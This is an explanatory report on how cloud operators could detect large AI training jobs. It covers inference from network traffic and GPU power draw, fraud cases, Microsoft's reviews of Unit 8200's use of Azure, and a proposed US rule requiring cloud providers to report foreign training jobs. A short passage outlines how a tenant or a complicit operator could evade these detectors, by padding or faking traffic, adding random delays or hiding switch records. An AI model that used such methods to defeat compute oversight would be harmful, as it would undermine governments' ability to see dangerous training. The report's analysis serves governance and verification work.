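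These are strong results, but Jiang and colleagues could check only their coworkers' jobs, because privacy rules kept them from seeing other tenants' settings. They also tested the software only on training jobs. On a platform built for training, one can reasonably assume that a group of GPUs exchanging data is a training job. On a general cloud, the first step would also find scientific simulations and chatbots running on several machines. The later steps would help to rule out a chatbot, whose traffic depends on when people use it and lacks the large exchange between copies of the model at the end of each training step. Simulations could be harder to distinguish, since many also calculate and exchange data in a regular cycle.

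The one-minute window could also cause errors. If it included no data-parallel exchange, the 16-machine job would look like four separate four-machine jobs. A minute is usually long enough, since Alibaba's engineers say a typical step takes about 30 seconds, but it would be too short for a tenant whose model copies exchanged results only once an hour. The operator could use a longer window, but would have to suspect the problem first.

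LLMPrism doesn't estimate the size of the model, though an engineer could make a rough attempt from the same records. Suppose each GPU in the example sends 6 gigabytes in the burst at the end of a step. In a common method of combining results, called a ring, each of *N* GPUs sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of its own corrections. With four copies, that is 1.5 times:

6 GB ÷ 1.5 = 4 GB of corrections per GPU

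4 GB ÷ 2 bytes per weight = 2 billion weights per GPU

2 billion × 32 GPUs per copy = 64 billion weights

If the tenant used four bytes per weight instead of two, the estimate would be 32 billion weights, and some methods of splitting a model would need a different formula. An engineer could still tell a model with 60 billion weights from one with a trillion.

### SkeletonHunter: the rhythm of each network card

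Alibaba Cloud has a similar system for customers who train models in containers, which are packages that hold a program and the software it needs. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a service with more than 40,000 GPUs and about 2,000 training tasks running at once. Customers request the containers for a task together, so Alibaba knows which containers belong to each task, but it doesn't know how the customer has divided the model among them.

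SkeletonHunter measures the traffic through each container's network cards every second. Cards doing the same work in different copies of the model have traffic bursts with the same rhythm, so the software converts the readings into frequencies and groups cards whose frequencies match. The groups should be about the same size, and two cards in the same machine can't be in the same group.

In the 16-machine example, with one network card per GPU, this should produce 32 groups of four cards, which would indicate four copies of the model, each using 32 GPUs. SkeletonHunter could then put the pipeline stages in order, because bursts reach the first stage slightly before the second.

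The purpose is to reduce testing. The operator finds a bad connection by sending small test messages between machines, but a large job has too many possible routes to test them all. In a 512-GPU task described by Liu and colleagues, each GPU needs to reach only nine others. A simpler method would test about 64 per GPU, even after removing routes that training software never uses.

SkeletonHunter found 4,816 network failures in six months. About 98% of its alerts were real, and it caught over 99% of the failures. These figures suggest that it identifies the important connections correctly, because otherwise it would have missed failures on connections it had stopped testing. They don't directly measure how well it infers how a model is divided.

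The service is less useful as evidence about very large jobs. Its averages work out to about 20 GPUs per task, and the largest tasks that Liu and colleagues plot use only about 2,048 GPUs. They also say that professional customers can make full use of physical clusters, while containers suit less specialized users, so a company training on 38,000 accelerators would probably rent the physical machines. The network cards would still produce the same kinds of bursts, but this system might not measure them.

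### If the customer or the operator doesn't cooperate

LLMPrism and SkeletonHunter show that an operator can recognize the structure of a training job without opening the customer's files. But both are designed to repair jobs for customers who want them to run well, and neither paper tests what happens when a customer tries to mislead the software.

Encryption would do little to disguise a job, because the records concern the size and timing of the traffic. Sending meaningless data would work better. LLMPrism joins two groups if it finds a single flow between them, so a tenant could make several unrelated jobs look like one by sending a little data between them. The tenant could also add random delays or pad all transfers to the same size, but this would slow the job or use more of the network. Disguising the network traffic may not be enough, because the job's rhythm can also appear in power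 readings.

An easier option for a complicit operator is to stop copying records from the switches that serve the secret job, or to restrict who can open them. On a shared platform, reliability engineers might notice that a large block of machines was missing from LLMPrism's timelines, because it sends them to software the engineers use every day. This is another reason to run the job on a separate cluster. The engineers there would probably still want the records, because otherwise they would have to find slow links by hand.

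It is unclear how widely other operators use such software. The systems described here come from Alibaba, ByteDance and a platform that is probably Huawei's, so they aren't evidence that AWS, Microsoft, Google or CoreWeave runs anything comparable. More operators have the necessary data than have the software. Jiang and colleagues say that companies running training platforms typically monitor traffic at the switches already, and they cite a tool at Meta as an example. An operator with those records and a few good network engineers could probably build a basic version of LLMPrism.

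## Experiments that tell training from other work by telemetry and power draw

In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning* (2022), Weiss, McDonald and colleagues used GPU readings from MIT's SuperCloud cluster to identify which neural network a job was running, with more than 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that a cloud company could match this, because researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on only a few types of machine. They also warned that even a 5% error rate could mean reporting too many innocent customers to a regulator.

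The result also doesn't show whether the software can tell training from other work, which is what an operator would want to know. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains that every labelled job was a training job. Four experiments in 2026 tested more directly whether a system could recognize training when the tenant doesn't mention it.

### The rhythm of a training job

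A training job repeats the same cycle for as long as it runs. Each step has four parts:

1. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions from a batch of data.
2. In the backward pass, the software works out how each weight contributed to the errors. This takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass.
3. The GPUs exchange their results.
4. In the optimizer update, the software changes the weights.

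The first two parts keep the GPUs' arithmetic circuits busy and use the most power. The GPUs use less power during the exchange, because they mostly wait for the network, and during the update, because it mainly moves numbers in and out of memory. In the published measurements that Kimpson and colleagues rely on, the cycle repeats about once a second, calculation takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

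Inference needs only the forward pass. A chatbot first reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates its answer piece by piece, which depends more on the speed of the GPU's memory. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the serving software constantly adds and removes them, so power use rises and falls without a regular rhythm.

The difference becomes easier to see as a job grows. Suppose that each of 10,000 GPUs rises and falls by 200 watts. In a training job they do so together:

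10,000 × 200 W = 2 MW

If the GPUs were serving separate groups of users, their ups and downs would mostly cancel out. Independent fluctuations grow only with the square root of the number of machines:

√10,000 × 200 W = 20 kW

A single GPU shows much less of the rhythm because it has no other GPUs to wait for. When Kimpson and colleagues measured training on one A100, the cycle changed its power draw by only about 0.4%. Experiments on single GPUs therefore have to rely on other signs of training.

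### Readings that many operators already collect

The first of the four experiments, published in June as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings available through Nvidia's standard management software. Once a second, the researchers recorded how busy the GPU's cores and memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving into and out of the GPU. Collecting these nine readings does not require seeing the customer's code or model.

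The researchers ran 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI workloads, such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. (A table in the paper lists only 16 non-AI workloads.) They made 1,404 recordings on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200, with at most eight GPUs working together. The average run lasted less than three minutes.

They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the readings, such as whether power draw is above a certain level. From 30 seconds of readings, the program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on runs it had not been trained on.

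In a harder test, the researchers removed every run of one ordinary workload from the program's examples and then had it classify that workload. Its accuracy averaged 97.6%. When they trained the program on eight types of GPU and tested it on a ninth, it was more than 99% accurate.

In the main test, the program caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. That false-alarm rate matters a great deal to an operator with thousands of customers.

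Many operators could collect these readings with their existing monitoring. But the readings come from the GPU's driver, so on bare metal the tenant would have to share them. The researchers assumed that a tenant hiding its work from the operator would not control the underlying operating system, but a bare-metal tenant does control it.

The researchers expect energy to remain a useful clue because training needs about three times as much computation as inference to process the same amount of text. But energy use alone doesn't identify training, because a GPU running inference on three times as much text would use roughly as much energy, and the operator normally doesn't know how much text a customer has processed. The program has to rely on how the readings change over time and in relation to each other.

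### Closer measurements of a single GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried to recognize training from electric current alone. In an experiment published in September, they clamped a probe around the cables supplying one Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, using 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Of these, 510 showed training, 170 inference and 250 other work.

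Their program sorted the recordings into the three classes with 97% accuracy, even for language models that it had not seen before. Accuracy can be misleading when one class is much larger than the others. A program that called every recording "training" would have been right 55% of the time here. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore also reported an F1 score, which combines two measures:

- **Precision** is the share of the program's alarms that are correct.
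- **Recall** is the share of the real cases that the program finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, suppose there are 100 training jobs, and a program finds 90 of them but also flags 30 other jobs. Its precision is 90 out of 120, or 75%, and its recall is 90%. This gives an F1 score of 0.82, where a perfect score is 1. Gargiulo and Kulp averaged the F1 scores of the three classes, giving each class the same weight, and got 0.955, so the program did well on the smaller classes too.

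The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, which appeared as a short, quiet period with its own mix of frequencies. Gargiulo and Kulp set up the experiment so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. This would be harder on a very large job. Alibaba's engineers gave 30 seconds as the length of a typical step, and at that pace most five-second recordings would contain no update.

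An operator's existing meters are far too slow for this method. Accuracy was still 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the data to about 38,000 measurements a second, but ordinary GPU monitoring takes one reading a second. The operator would have to install a probe and fast recording equipment on every GPU it wanted to check. It might check only a sample, because all the GPUs in a large training job do similar work.

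The inference recordings also covered only models reading prompts, not generating text. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's program on new recordings from another experiment. One version, which had learned from extra examples of disguised training, labelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of them. Kimpson's recording equipment and some of the calculations differed from the originals, which may partly explain the errors. Still, a program that was 97% accurate in one laboratory could fail completely on an ordinary task elsewhere, with little warning to the operator.

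Kimpson's own method has the customer declare what it will run, then checks whether the electrical current looks like that work, so the software doesn't have to recognize training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, using a small language model with 168 million weights. The software learned from recordings of three permitted activities: generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. It then scored how unusual each new five-second stretch looked, and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches were too unusual.

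The software detected all 188 periods of undeclared training in the test, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for almost all of that time. The GPU spent less than half an hour generating text and no time processing prompts. With so little data, the true rate during text generation could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

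Even at one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 38,000 GPUs would produce about 4,300 false alarms an hour, too many for the operator to manage. The operator would need a way to combine results from many GPUs, which Kimpson didn't test.

The method also depends on having a complete set of examples. When Kimpson left idle time out of the examples, the software was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. When the examples came from a single session, it flagged 29% of text generation on other days. A customer that serves many models would have to provide recordings of each one and add more whenever its work changed.

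An alarm doesn't mean that the customer is training a model, either. Undeclared non-AI calculations kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. An operator could ask the customer what had changed, and most customers would probably have an innocent answer. Existing meters couldn't supply the signal, because the software needs the same kind of fast probe as the September experiment.

### The power use of a whole building

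In their October experiment, Kimpson and colleagues looked for the rhythm of training in the power supply of an entire data centre. They simulated a building in which one main job took 90% of the peak power available for AI, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) jobs shared the rest. They then replaced the main job with inference and tested whether a detector could tell the difference.

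The detector works on five minutes of power readings at a time:

1. It cuts them into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. For each piece, it measures the strength of every rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. It looks for a strong rhythm that continues from one piece to the next. The rhythm may speed up or slow down, but the detector lowers the score for each change.
4. It reports training if the final score is above a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set this threshold so that 1% of the simulated records without a large training job would also exceed it.

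The third step allows for irregular timing in real training jobs. An overheated GPU or a congested network link can slow training steps for seconds or hours at a time. A simpler detector, which looked for a fixed rhythm, found 98% of the training runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The new detector found all the runs in both cases, and 96% when the drift was very large.

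Operators already have power meters in suitable places, but those meters may not be fast enough. The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it found only about a third of the training runs. A facility team that kept only one-minute averages would see how much power the building used but none of the rhythm. Installing faster meters should be much less work than putting a probe on every GPU, since one meter can cover a whole building.

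A false-alarm rate of 1% is also too high for a detector that makes a new decision every five minutes. It would make 288 decisions a day, and so raise about three false alarms daily in a building without a large training job. To reduce these, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from each five-minute record with the evidence from earlier ones, and raised an alarm as soon as the combined evidence was strong enough. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training job, this test gave only three false alarms.

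These figures depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real data centre. The training part uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to create their own model of inference and didn't check it against real power readings. They did make the task harder in one respect, because their inference job fluctuates like one large service, whereas the fluctuations of many separate copies of a chatbot would partly cancel out.

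Other equipment and jobs can produce a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100's own power controls caused a cycle that repeated 0.31 to 0.45 times a second whenever its workload varied. Running a model on a large batch of stored documents, rather than to answer users, may also create a regular pattern. The detector would report a steady rhythm in each case, and someone would have to find the cause.

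Long training steps may be a bigger problem. The slowest rhythm the detector looks for repeats every three seconds or a little more, while a job with Alibaba's typical 30-second step would repeat about nine times more slowly. The job might still have a faster rhythm within each step as the GPUs work through smaller batches of data, but the simulation doesn't include this. The operator could also search for slower rhythms by using longer stretches of data. Equipment that evens out power use, such as Meta's, could weaken the pattern at any speed.

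### Why size comes first

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if large training runs are rare. Suppose an operator has 10,000 jobs, five of which are large training runs. Its detector finds all five but has a false-alarm rate of 3%, about the same as in the June experiment. The operator can run the detector on every job or only on the 20 largest.

| | All 10,000 jobs | The 20 largest jobs |
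|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 5 | 5 |
| Other jobs | 9,995 | 15 |
| Expected false alarms at 3% | About 300 | 0.45 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1.6% | 92% |

If the operator checks every job, its staff will get about 305 alarms, 300 of them false. At an hour per alarm, one person would need nearly eight weeks to review them. Staff would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before then.

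If the operator checks only the 20 largest jobs, it can expect fewer than one false alarm, with a 63% chance of none. To get as few false alarms from checking all 10,000 jobs, it would need a detector with a false-alarm rate of about 0.0045%, less than 1/600 of the rate in the example. None of the four experiments comes close to showing that this is possible.

The example overstates how useful the detector would be, because it assumes that none of the other 9,995 jobs are training. On a real AI cloud, thousands of them might be small training jobs. Even a perfect detector would label all of those as training, and the operator would still have to work out which five jobs were large. Repeated checks would also produce more false alarms, since the June false-alarm rate applies to 30 seconds of readings and a job may run for months.

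Size is therefore the best first filter. It takes the operator almost no extra work, because its capacity planners and billing staff already know how many machines each customer has. The filter is weaker when one account runs several jobs, though software such as LLMPrism could help to separate them.

Heim and colleagues recommend roughly this process. The operator first lists the types of cluster it offers that are large and fast enough to train a leading model. It collects labelled examples of different work on those clusters and uses them to set up a detector. When a customer asks for such a cluster, the operator checks the customer's identity and asks what the machines are for. It uses the detector to check the answer, and staff look into any uncertain result.

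With only 20 customers to check, the operator may hardly need a detector, because an account manager could call them all in a week. The detector becomes useful when a customer refuses to answer or gives an answer that doesn't match what the engineers see.

### What the four experiments didn't test

The detectors still detected most of the training that was deliberately disguised, but in some tests the most effective disguises cut the rate to below half.

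The largest real system measured in these experiments had eight GPUs, and the only evidence about a whole data centre comes from a simulation. Larger jobs should be easier to recognize because their GPUs work in step, and the network traffic that engineers at Platform-X and Alibaba measured on larger jobs supports this. But a big cluster also has failed machines, restarts and uneven cooling, none of which appear in a three-minute test on eight healthy GPUs. Kimpson and colleagues have planned a study with real GPUs and an external meter, but they don't yet have the equipment.

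Mixed jobs are another gap, because ordinary recordings in the June and September experiments normally contained one kind of work at a time. A real customer may train a model, test it and serve an older version to users on the same cluster, and change the balance from hour to hour. In the October simulation, the detector could still find a training job that used only a fifth of the AI power, but it couldn't tell which customer a rhythm came from or how large that customer's job was. In a building where some tenants are openly fine-tuning models, the operator would need other records to decide whether the rhythm came from them.

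Reinforcement learning could be even harder to identify as training, and none of the four experiments lists it among its workloads. In a typical setup for language models, the model writes many answers to a set of problems, software scores them, and a training step makes the better answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference. If the customer uses separate GPUs for writing and training, a detector that examines one GPU at a time could correctly label most of them as inference and miss that they are helping to train a model. The whole job's rhythm may also be slow and irregular, because the training step has to wait for answers of different lengths.

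An operator might do better by comparing the GPU readings with the customer's internet traffic. A busy chatbot sends its answers over the internet to users, while most of the text generated during reinforcement learning can stay inside the cluster. If thousands of GPUs seem to be running inference for weeks but send very little to the internet, a network engineer would have good reason to ask whether the output is going to users.

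## Customers who hid what they were doing: two cryptocurrency-mining frauds and an Israeli military unit on Azure

An engineer who asks a customer what thousands of machines are doing may get a false answer. In two criminal cases, men deceived cloud companies into giving them millions of dollars' worth of computing, which they used to mine cryptocurrency. An Israeli military unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft says it didn't know. None of these customers was training an AI model, but a company training one would deal with the same kinds of staff and leave similar usage records.

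Cryptocurrency miners compete to verify transactions, and the winner receives new coins. Mining takes huge numbers of repetitive calculations, which GPUs did well for coins such as Ether at the time of both frauds. Mining machines can work separately, whereas accelerators training a model need a shared network. A miner can therefore use spare machines in any building, and capacity planners don't have to clear a large block of machines for one customer.

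### Ho Jun Jia and the game developer's account

Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, opened an AWS account in his own name in 2016. AWS barred him after a few months because he couldn't pay, according to The New Paper's *Singaporean impersonated US game developer chairman to buy $7m of cloud services* (2022). In November 2017 he got around the ban by posing as Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the video-game company Riot Games, whose personal and credit-card details he had obtained illegally.

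The new account used about $5.2 million of computing in less than three months. AWS suspended it more than once to check the customer's identity, but each time Ho produced documents that satisfied the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* (2019) alleges that he also persuaded cloud providers to give him more privileges, processing power, storage, and time to pay. Merrill's identity probably helped, because the head of a large game company could plausibly need a lot of computing. Merrill's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud.

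In December, Ho used about $1.87 million of computing, and AWS failed to collect the money from Merrill's card. Ho persuaded AWS to continue the service anyway. He used another $3.21 million by 27 January 2018, when AWS suspended the account because it couldn't reach him after several emails about earlier bills. His daily use had risen from about $60,000 in December to nearly $120,000 in January.

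The Justice Department says Ho was briefly one of AWS's largest consumers of "data usage by volume". It doesn't define the measure, and prosecutors have some incentive to make a fraud sound big. But if the claim is roughly right, AWS staff who followed usage had ample opportunity to notice the account. The court reports describe checks on Ho's identity and requests for payment, but don't mention anyone asking what the machines were doing.

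Ho also posed as Merrill to obtain about $250,000 of services from Google, The Star (2022) reported. He tried the scheme on AWS again under another man's name, but got only $21 worth of services.

Singapore's police were investigating by March 2019, more than a year after AWS cut Ho off, according to *Mined Over Matter* (Yeo, 2024), an article on the police force's website. Officers arrested him that September. In March 2022 he pleaded guilty to 12 charges, including an unrelated drug offence, and in June a Singapore court sentenced him to 10 years in jail. Merrill got his money back, but Ho had made no restitution by the time he was sentenced.

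### Charles Parks and the 10,000 students

Charles O. Parks III, of Omaha, Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers between January and August 2021. Prosecutors didn't name the providers, but DCD, a data-centre trade publication, points out that the indictment places their headquarters in Seattle and Redmond, which fits AWS and Microsoft. The Seattle company lost about $2.5 million and the Redmond company more than $969,000.

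Parks opened his accounts under various names and companies, including five accounts at one provider. He repeatedly asked the Seattle company for expensive GPU machines and launched tens of thousands of them, according to the indictment, as quoted by CCStartup. These were virtual machines, so probably far fewer were running at any one time.

In this case, staff did ask about usage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* describes inquiries about Parks's "questionable data usage" and growing unpaid balances. Parks told one provider that he was building an online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the company nor the students existed.

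The providers still approved higher levels of service. They also agreed to let him pay later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). It's unclear how many of these approvals came after staff had started asking questions.

The provider could probably have checked Parks's story from his network traffic, without looking inside his machines. Ten thousand students taking online courses would produce a lot of internet traffic to many different addresses, while mining produces much less, mostly to a few. But the staff who heard the story and the staff who could see the network data may have been different people. A false story about a training job could be harder to disprove this way. A customer training a chatbot could claim to be training a weather model, and either job would send little traffic to the internet.

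Parks, like Ho, got into trouble over unpaid bills. Reddick reports in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* that one provider suspended his accounts for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity", but that twice he was using another account within a day.

Police arrested Parks in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, and in August 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. Parks also had to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz. The judge left the amount of restitution for later.

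### Alerts for mining and stolen accounts

Mining is easier to police than training because honest customers rarely have a reason to do it in the cloud. The Register notes that renting the machines usually costs more than the coins are worth, so a miner profits only by not paying. Parks used $3.5 million of computing to mine less than $1 million of cryptocurrency. Since 2022, Azure customers have needed Microsoft's explicit approval to mine.

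Operators can look for rented machines that contact known mining pools, where miners combine their work, and for accounts that suddenly start many GPU machines in unfamiliar regions. AWS's GuardDuty service alerts customers when their machines contact addresses linked to mining, and Google offers a service that scans a virtual machine's memory from outside the machine for mining software. Customers generally turn on these services to protect themselves against intruders, so a customer who is secretly mining has no reason to use them. The operator then has to rely on its own abuse team and on payment checks. Training has no equivalent of a mining pool, so operators can't detect it by looking for that kind of contact.

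Thieves also use other people's accounts. Digital Trends' *An Amazon crypto scam left its victim with a $45,000 bill* reports that Jonny Platt, an AWS customer, found the charge after an intruder had been mining on his account for several weeks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) describes attacks in which thieves steal access to AI models through a victim's cloud account. The fraudulent bills run into the hundreds of thousands, and criminals trade the stolen logins on underground markets.

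These attacks show that theft can go unnoticed until the bill arrives, but they would be a poor way to train a large model. If a thief took $500,000 of computing from each victim, for example, they would need 330 accounts to reach $165 million, the estimated cost of the 38,000-chip job from earlier sections. The machines would also be scattered across different networks.

### Unit 8200 and Microsoft's two reviews

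Unlike the cryptocurrency miners, the Israeli military used its own name, and Microsoft described its dealings with the country's defence ministry as a standard commercial relationship. In *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, Davies and Abraham (2025) reported for the Guardian that the arrangement began in late 2021, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, the military's surveillance agency. Sariel won Nadella's support for giving the unit a customized, separate area within Azure.

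Davies and Abraham found that the unit used this area to store audio of Palestinians' mobile calls from Gaza and the West Bank, adding millions of calls every day. The system had been running since 2022, according to *Palestinians' Calls Secretly Held in Microsoft Cloud*, Newser's summary of the investigation.

Microsoft had reviewed the military's use of its technology before the Guardian published the story in August 2025. Employees and members of the public had raised concerns about earlier media reports, so Microsoft investigated internally and hired an outside firm to help. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms of service or that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza.

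Microsoft also said it couldn't see software that customers run on their own servers and devices, or the Israeli government's cloud operations with other providers. Neither limit explains why the first review missed the phone calls, because the Guardian found them on Microsoft's own servers in Europe.

Nine days after the Guardian's story, Microsoft opened a second review with the law firm Covington & Burling and a technical consultancy. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described a more important limit in a September message to employees, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the company doesn't access customer content in this type of investigation and had not done so at any point. The reviewers instead used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

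Those records supported parts of the Guardian's story. They included information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the Guardian and said that some of its sources outside Microsoft had information the company couldn't access because of its privacy commitments.

Some of the records must have existed during the first review, since the archive had been growing for about three years. The difference was probably that the accusation was now much more specific. It named a unit and a type of data and gave the reviewers a reason to look at servers in Europe, so they knew which bills and emails to check.

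Without that help, the size of the archive would have revealed little. Straight Arrow News' *‘A million calls an hour’* put it at more than 200 million hours of audio by July 2025. Standard uncompressed phone audio takes 64,000 bits a second, or 28.8 megabytes an hour:

200 million hours × 28.8 MB ≈ 5,800 terabytes

A different audio format could easily halve or double this figure. Either way, billing staff would see thousands of terabytes on the ministry's account, as they would if it were storing satellite images, medical scans or backups. The ministry's use of AI services would narrow the possibilities a little. Microsoft had said in May that it supplied the ministry with AI language translation, which could process phone calls but also has many other uses.

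It is harder to establish what individual employees knew. According to Newser's summary, nobody told Nadella what the storage was for. TRT World's *Israel uses Microsoft to store “a million calls an hour”* (2025) reports that Microsoft denied knowing about the call data, but that internal documents and sources suggested close collaboration with the unit. Both accounts could be partly true, since engineers and account staff who helped set up the system might have known much more than senior executives. If so, the dozens of interviews in the first review didn't reveal this, perhaps because the reviewers spoke to the wrong people or some people kept quiet.

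On 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian's story, Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit within the ministry. This stopped specific cloud storage and AI services but didn't affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work in Israel. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to AWS, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon didn't respond to the newspaper's request for comment. If the move went ahead, AWS would have faced a similar problem to Microsoft's, though its staff would presumably have known about the unit from press coverage.

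The Irish Council for Civil Liberties later complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because Microsoft has its European headquarters in Ireland. The complaint alleges that processing the data facilitated war crimes.

### Knowing how much, but not what for

Missed payments give finance staff a reason to contact a customer and the operator a reason to cut it off. If a customer pays on time, nobody in the billing department has to understand what it is doing. Ho's fraud might have continued well beyond January if Merrill's staff had kept paying.

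The second Microsoft review suggests that usage records are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. If someone told an operator that a property company was secretly training a large model, staff could check within hours whether the company had rented enough accelerators, on one network, for long enough. Before the tip, the same records might have sat in the billing system for months without anyone thinking them odd.

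An operator could probably tell from network traffic and power use that a customer was training a model. It would probably have to open the customer's content to learn what the model was for, just as Microsoft would have had to open Unit 8200's files to learn what was in them. Microsoft kept its promise not to open customer content even while investigating alleged mass surveillance, so another operator would be unlikely to inspect a customer's model merely because it was large.

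A customer trying to train a leading model would face more questions at the start than Ho or Parks did. The table compares the two frauds with training runs of 10^26 and 10^27 operations, at the illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour used earlier.

| | Cost | Length | Average cost per day | H100s this would rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks, both providers | $3.5 million | 8 months | $14,000 | 300 |
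| Ho, on AWS | $5.2 million | 12 weeks | $60,000 | 1,300 |
| Run of 10^26 operations | $165 million | 90 days | $1.8 million | 38,000 |
| Run of 10^27 operations | $1.65 billion | 90 days | $18 million | 380,000 |

The smaller training run costs 30 to 50 times as much as either fraud, and the larger one more than 300 times as much. (The last column converts the frauds into present-day chips and doesn't show how many machines Ho and Parks really had.)

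Both men started with ordinary accounts, persuaded staff to raise their limits, and were billed after they had received the computing. A customer can't get 38,000 accelerators on one network that way, because the operator would normally want a contract, a credit check and probably a deposit before setting aside the machines. AWS tried to reach "Merrill" by email, but no operator would commit $165 million of machines to a customer it could reach only by email.

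These checks would stop most impostors, but their main purpose is to establish that the customer is real and can pay. A government or a rich company would pass them easily. A real weather-forecasting business could sign in its own name, pay a large deposit and then train something quite different. Unit 8200's commander discussed his plans with Microsoft's chief executive, yet the company says it didn't know about the phone calls.

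A complicit operator could also hide a training job in a separate area like the one Unit 8200 received. Governments have legitimate reasons to keep their data apart from other customers', so staff are used to restricted areas and to not asking what is in them. The operator would not need to invent an unusual explanation.

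## Whether what staff notice would reach a government

An operator's staff can know a good deal about a large training job without anyone outside the company hearing of it. A government could find out if the law required the operator to report the job, or if some of the staff told the government about it. A reporting law relies on the operator to obey, so disclosure by staff matters more when the operator wants to keep the job secret.

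### The rule the US proposed in January 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) carries out two executive orders. One, from January 2021, concerns foreign hackers who rent American servers. The other, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, contained the threshold of 10^26 operations.

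For the identity checks, a company would collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would then verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the customer or holds at least 25% of it. Each company could design its own procedure but would have to certify it every year and keep the records for two years after an account closed.

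The reporting duty covered any deal by or for a foreign person that led, or could lead, to the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. "Training" meant any process in which a model uses computing power to learn from data. The proposal didn't say how large the model had to be. The department planned to publish the technical conditions later, and i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, complained that nobody could comment on conditions they hadn't seen.

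Under the proposal, a cloud provider had 15 calendar days to report a deal, counted from the date of the deal or the date the provider learned of it. In the proposal's first example, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model that meets the conditions, and the agreement is reportable. If the machines were due a year later, the government would have nearly a year's notice. It would have much less warning if the provider learned the purpose only after training had begun, since 15 days is a sixth of a 90-day job. A foreign reseller had 15 days to tell the American provider, which had to file within 30 days of the deal.

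The proposal left out many of the jobs described in earlier sections. OpenAI's leases wouldn't have qualified, because OpenAI is American. An operator training a model for itself would have had no foreign customer to report. Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies didn't count as American providers. If a company trained a model for a foreign customer on machines in someone else's building, the company would have had to report the job, but the building's owner wouldn't.

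### What would count as knowing

The Bureau defined "knowledge" to include both certainty and awareness of a high probability. Officials could infer that awareness if someone consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning the facts. The definition resembles the one in US export-control rules. When explaining the penalties, the Bureau went slightly further, referring to deals that a company "knows or should know" about.

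An account manager whose customer has described the model would clearly know. A network engineer who sees 38,000 accelerators pause together every few seconds has good evidence of training, but may not know that the customer is foreign. The definition leaves unclear whether an engineer's suspicion counts as the company's knowledge. American courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so the company might have a duty to report something its lawyers had never heard of.

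This could discourage an operator from developing software like LLMPrism, which recognizes training jobs from network traffic. Once the software had labelled a foreign customer's job as training, the operator would find it hard to deny knowing about it. The words about avoiding facts seem intended to prevent this, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove why an operator had not built such software.

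The maximum civil fine was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal. For the $165 million job from earlier sections, that would be about $330 million. Deliberate violations could also bring criminal penalties. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, put these at up to $1 million and 20 years in prison and asked the department to drop the criminal penalties.

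### What cloud companies said they could see

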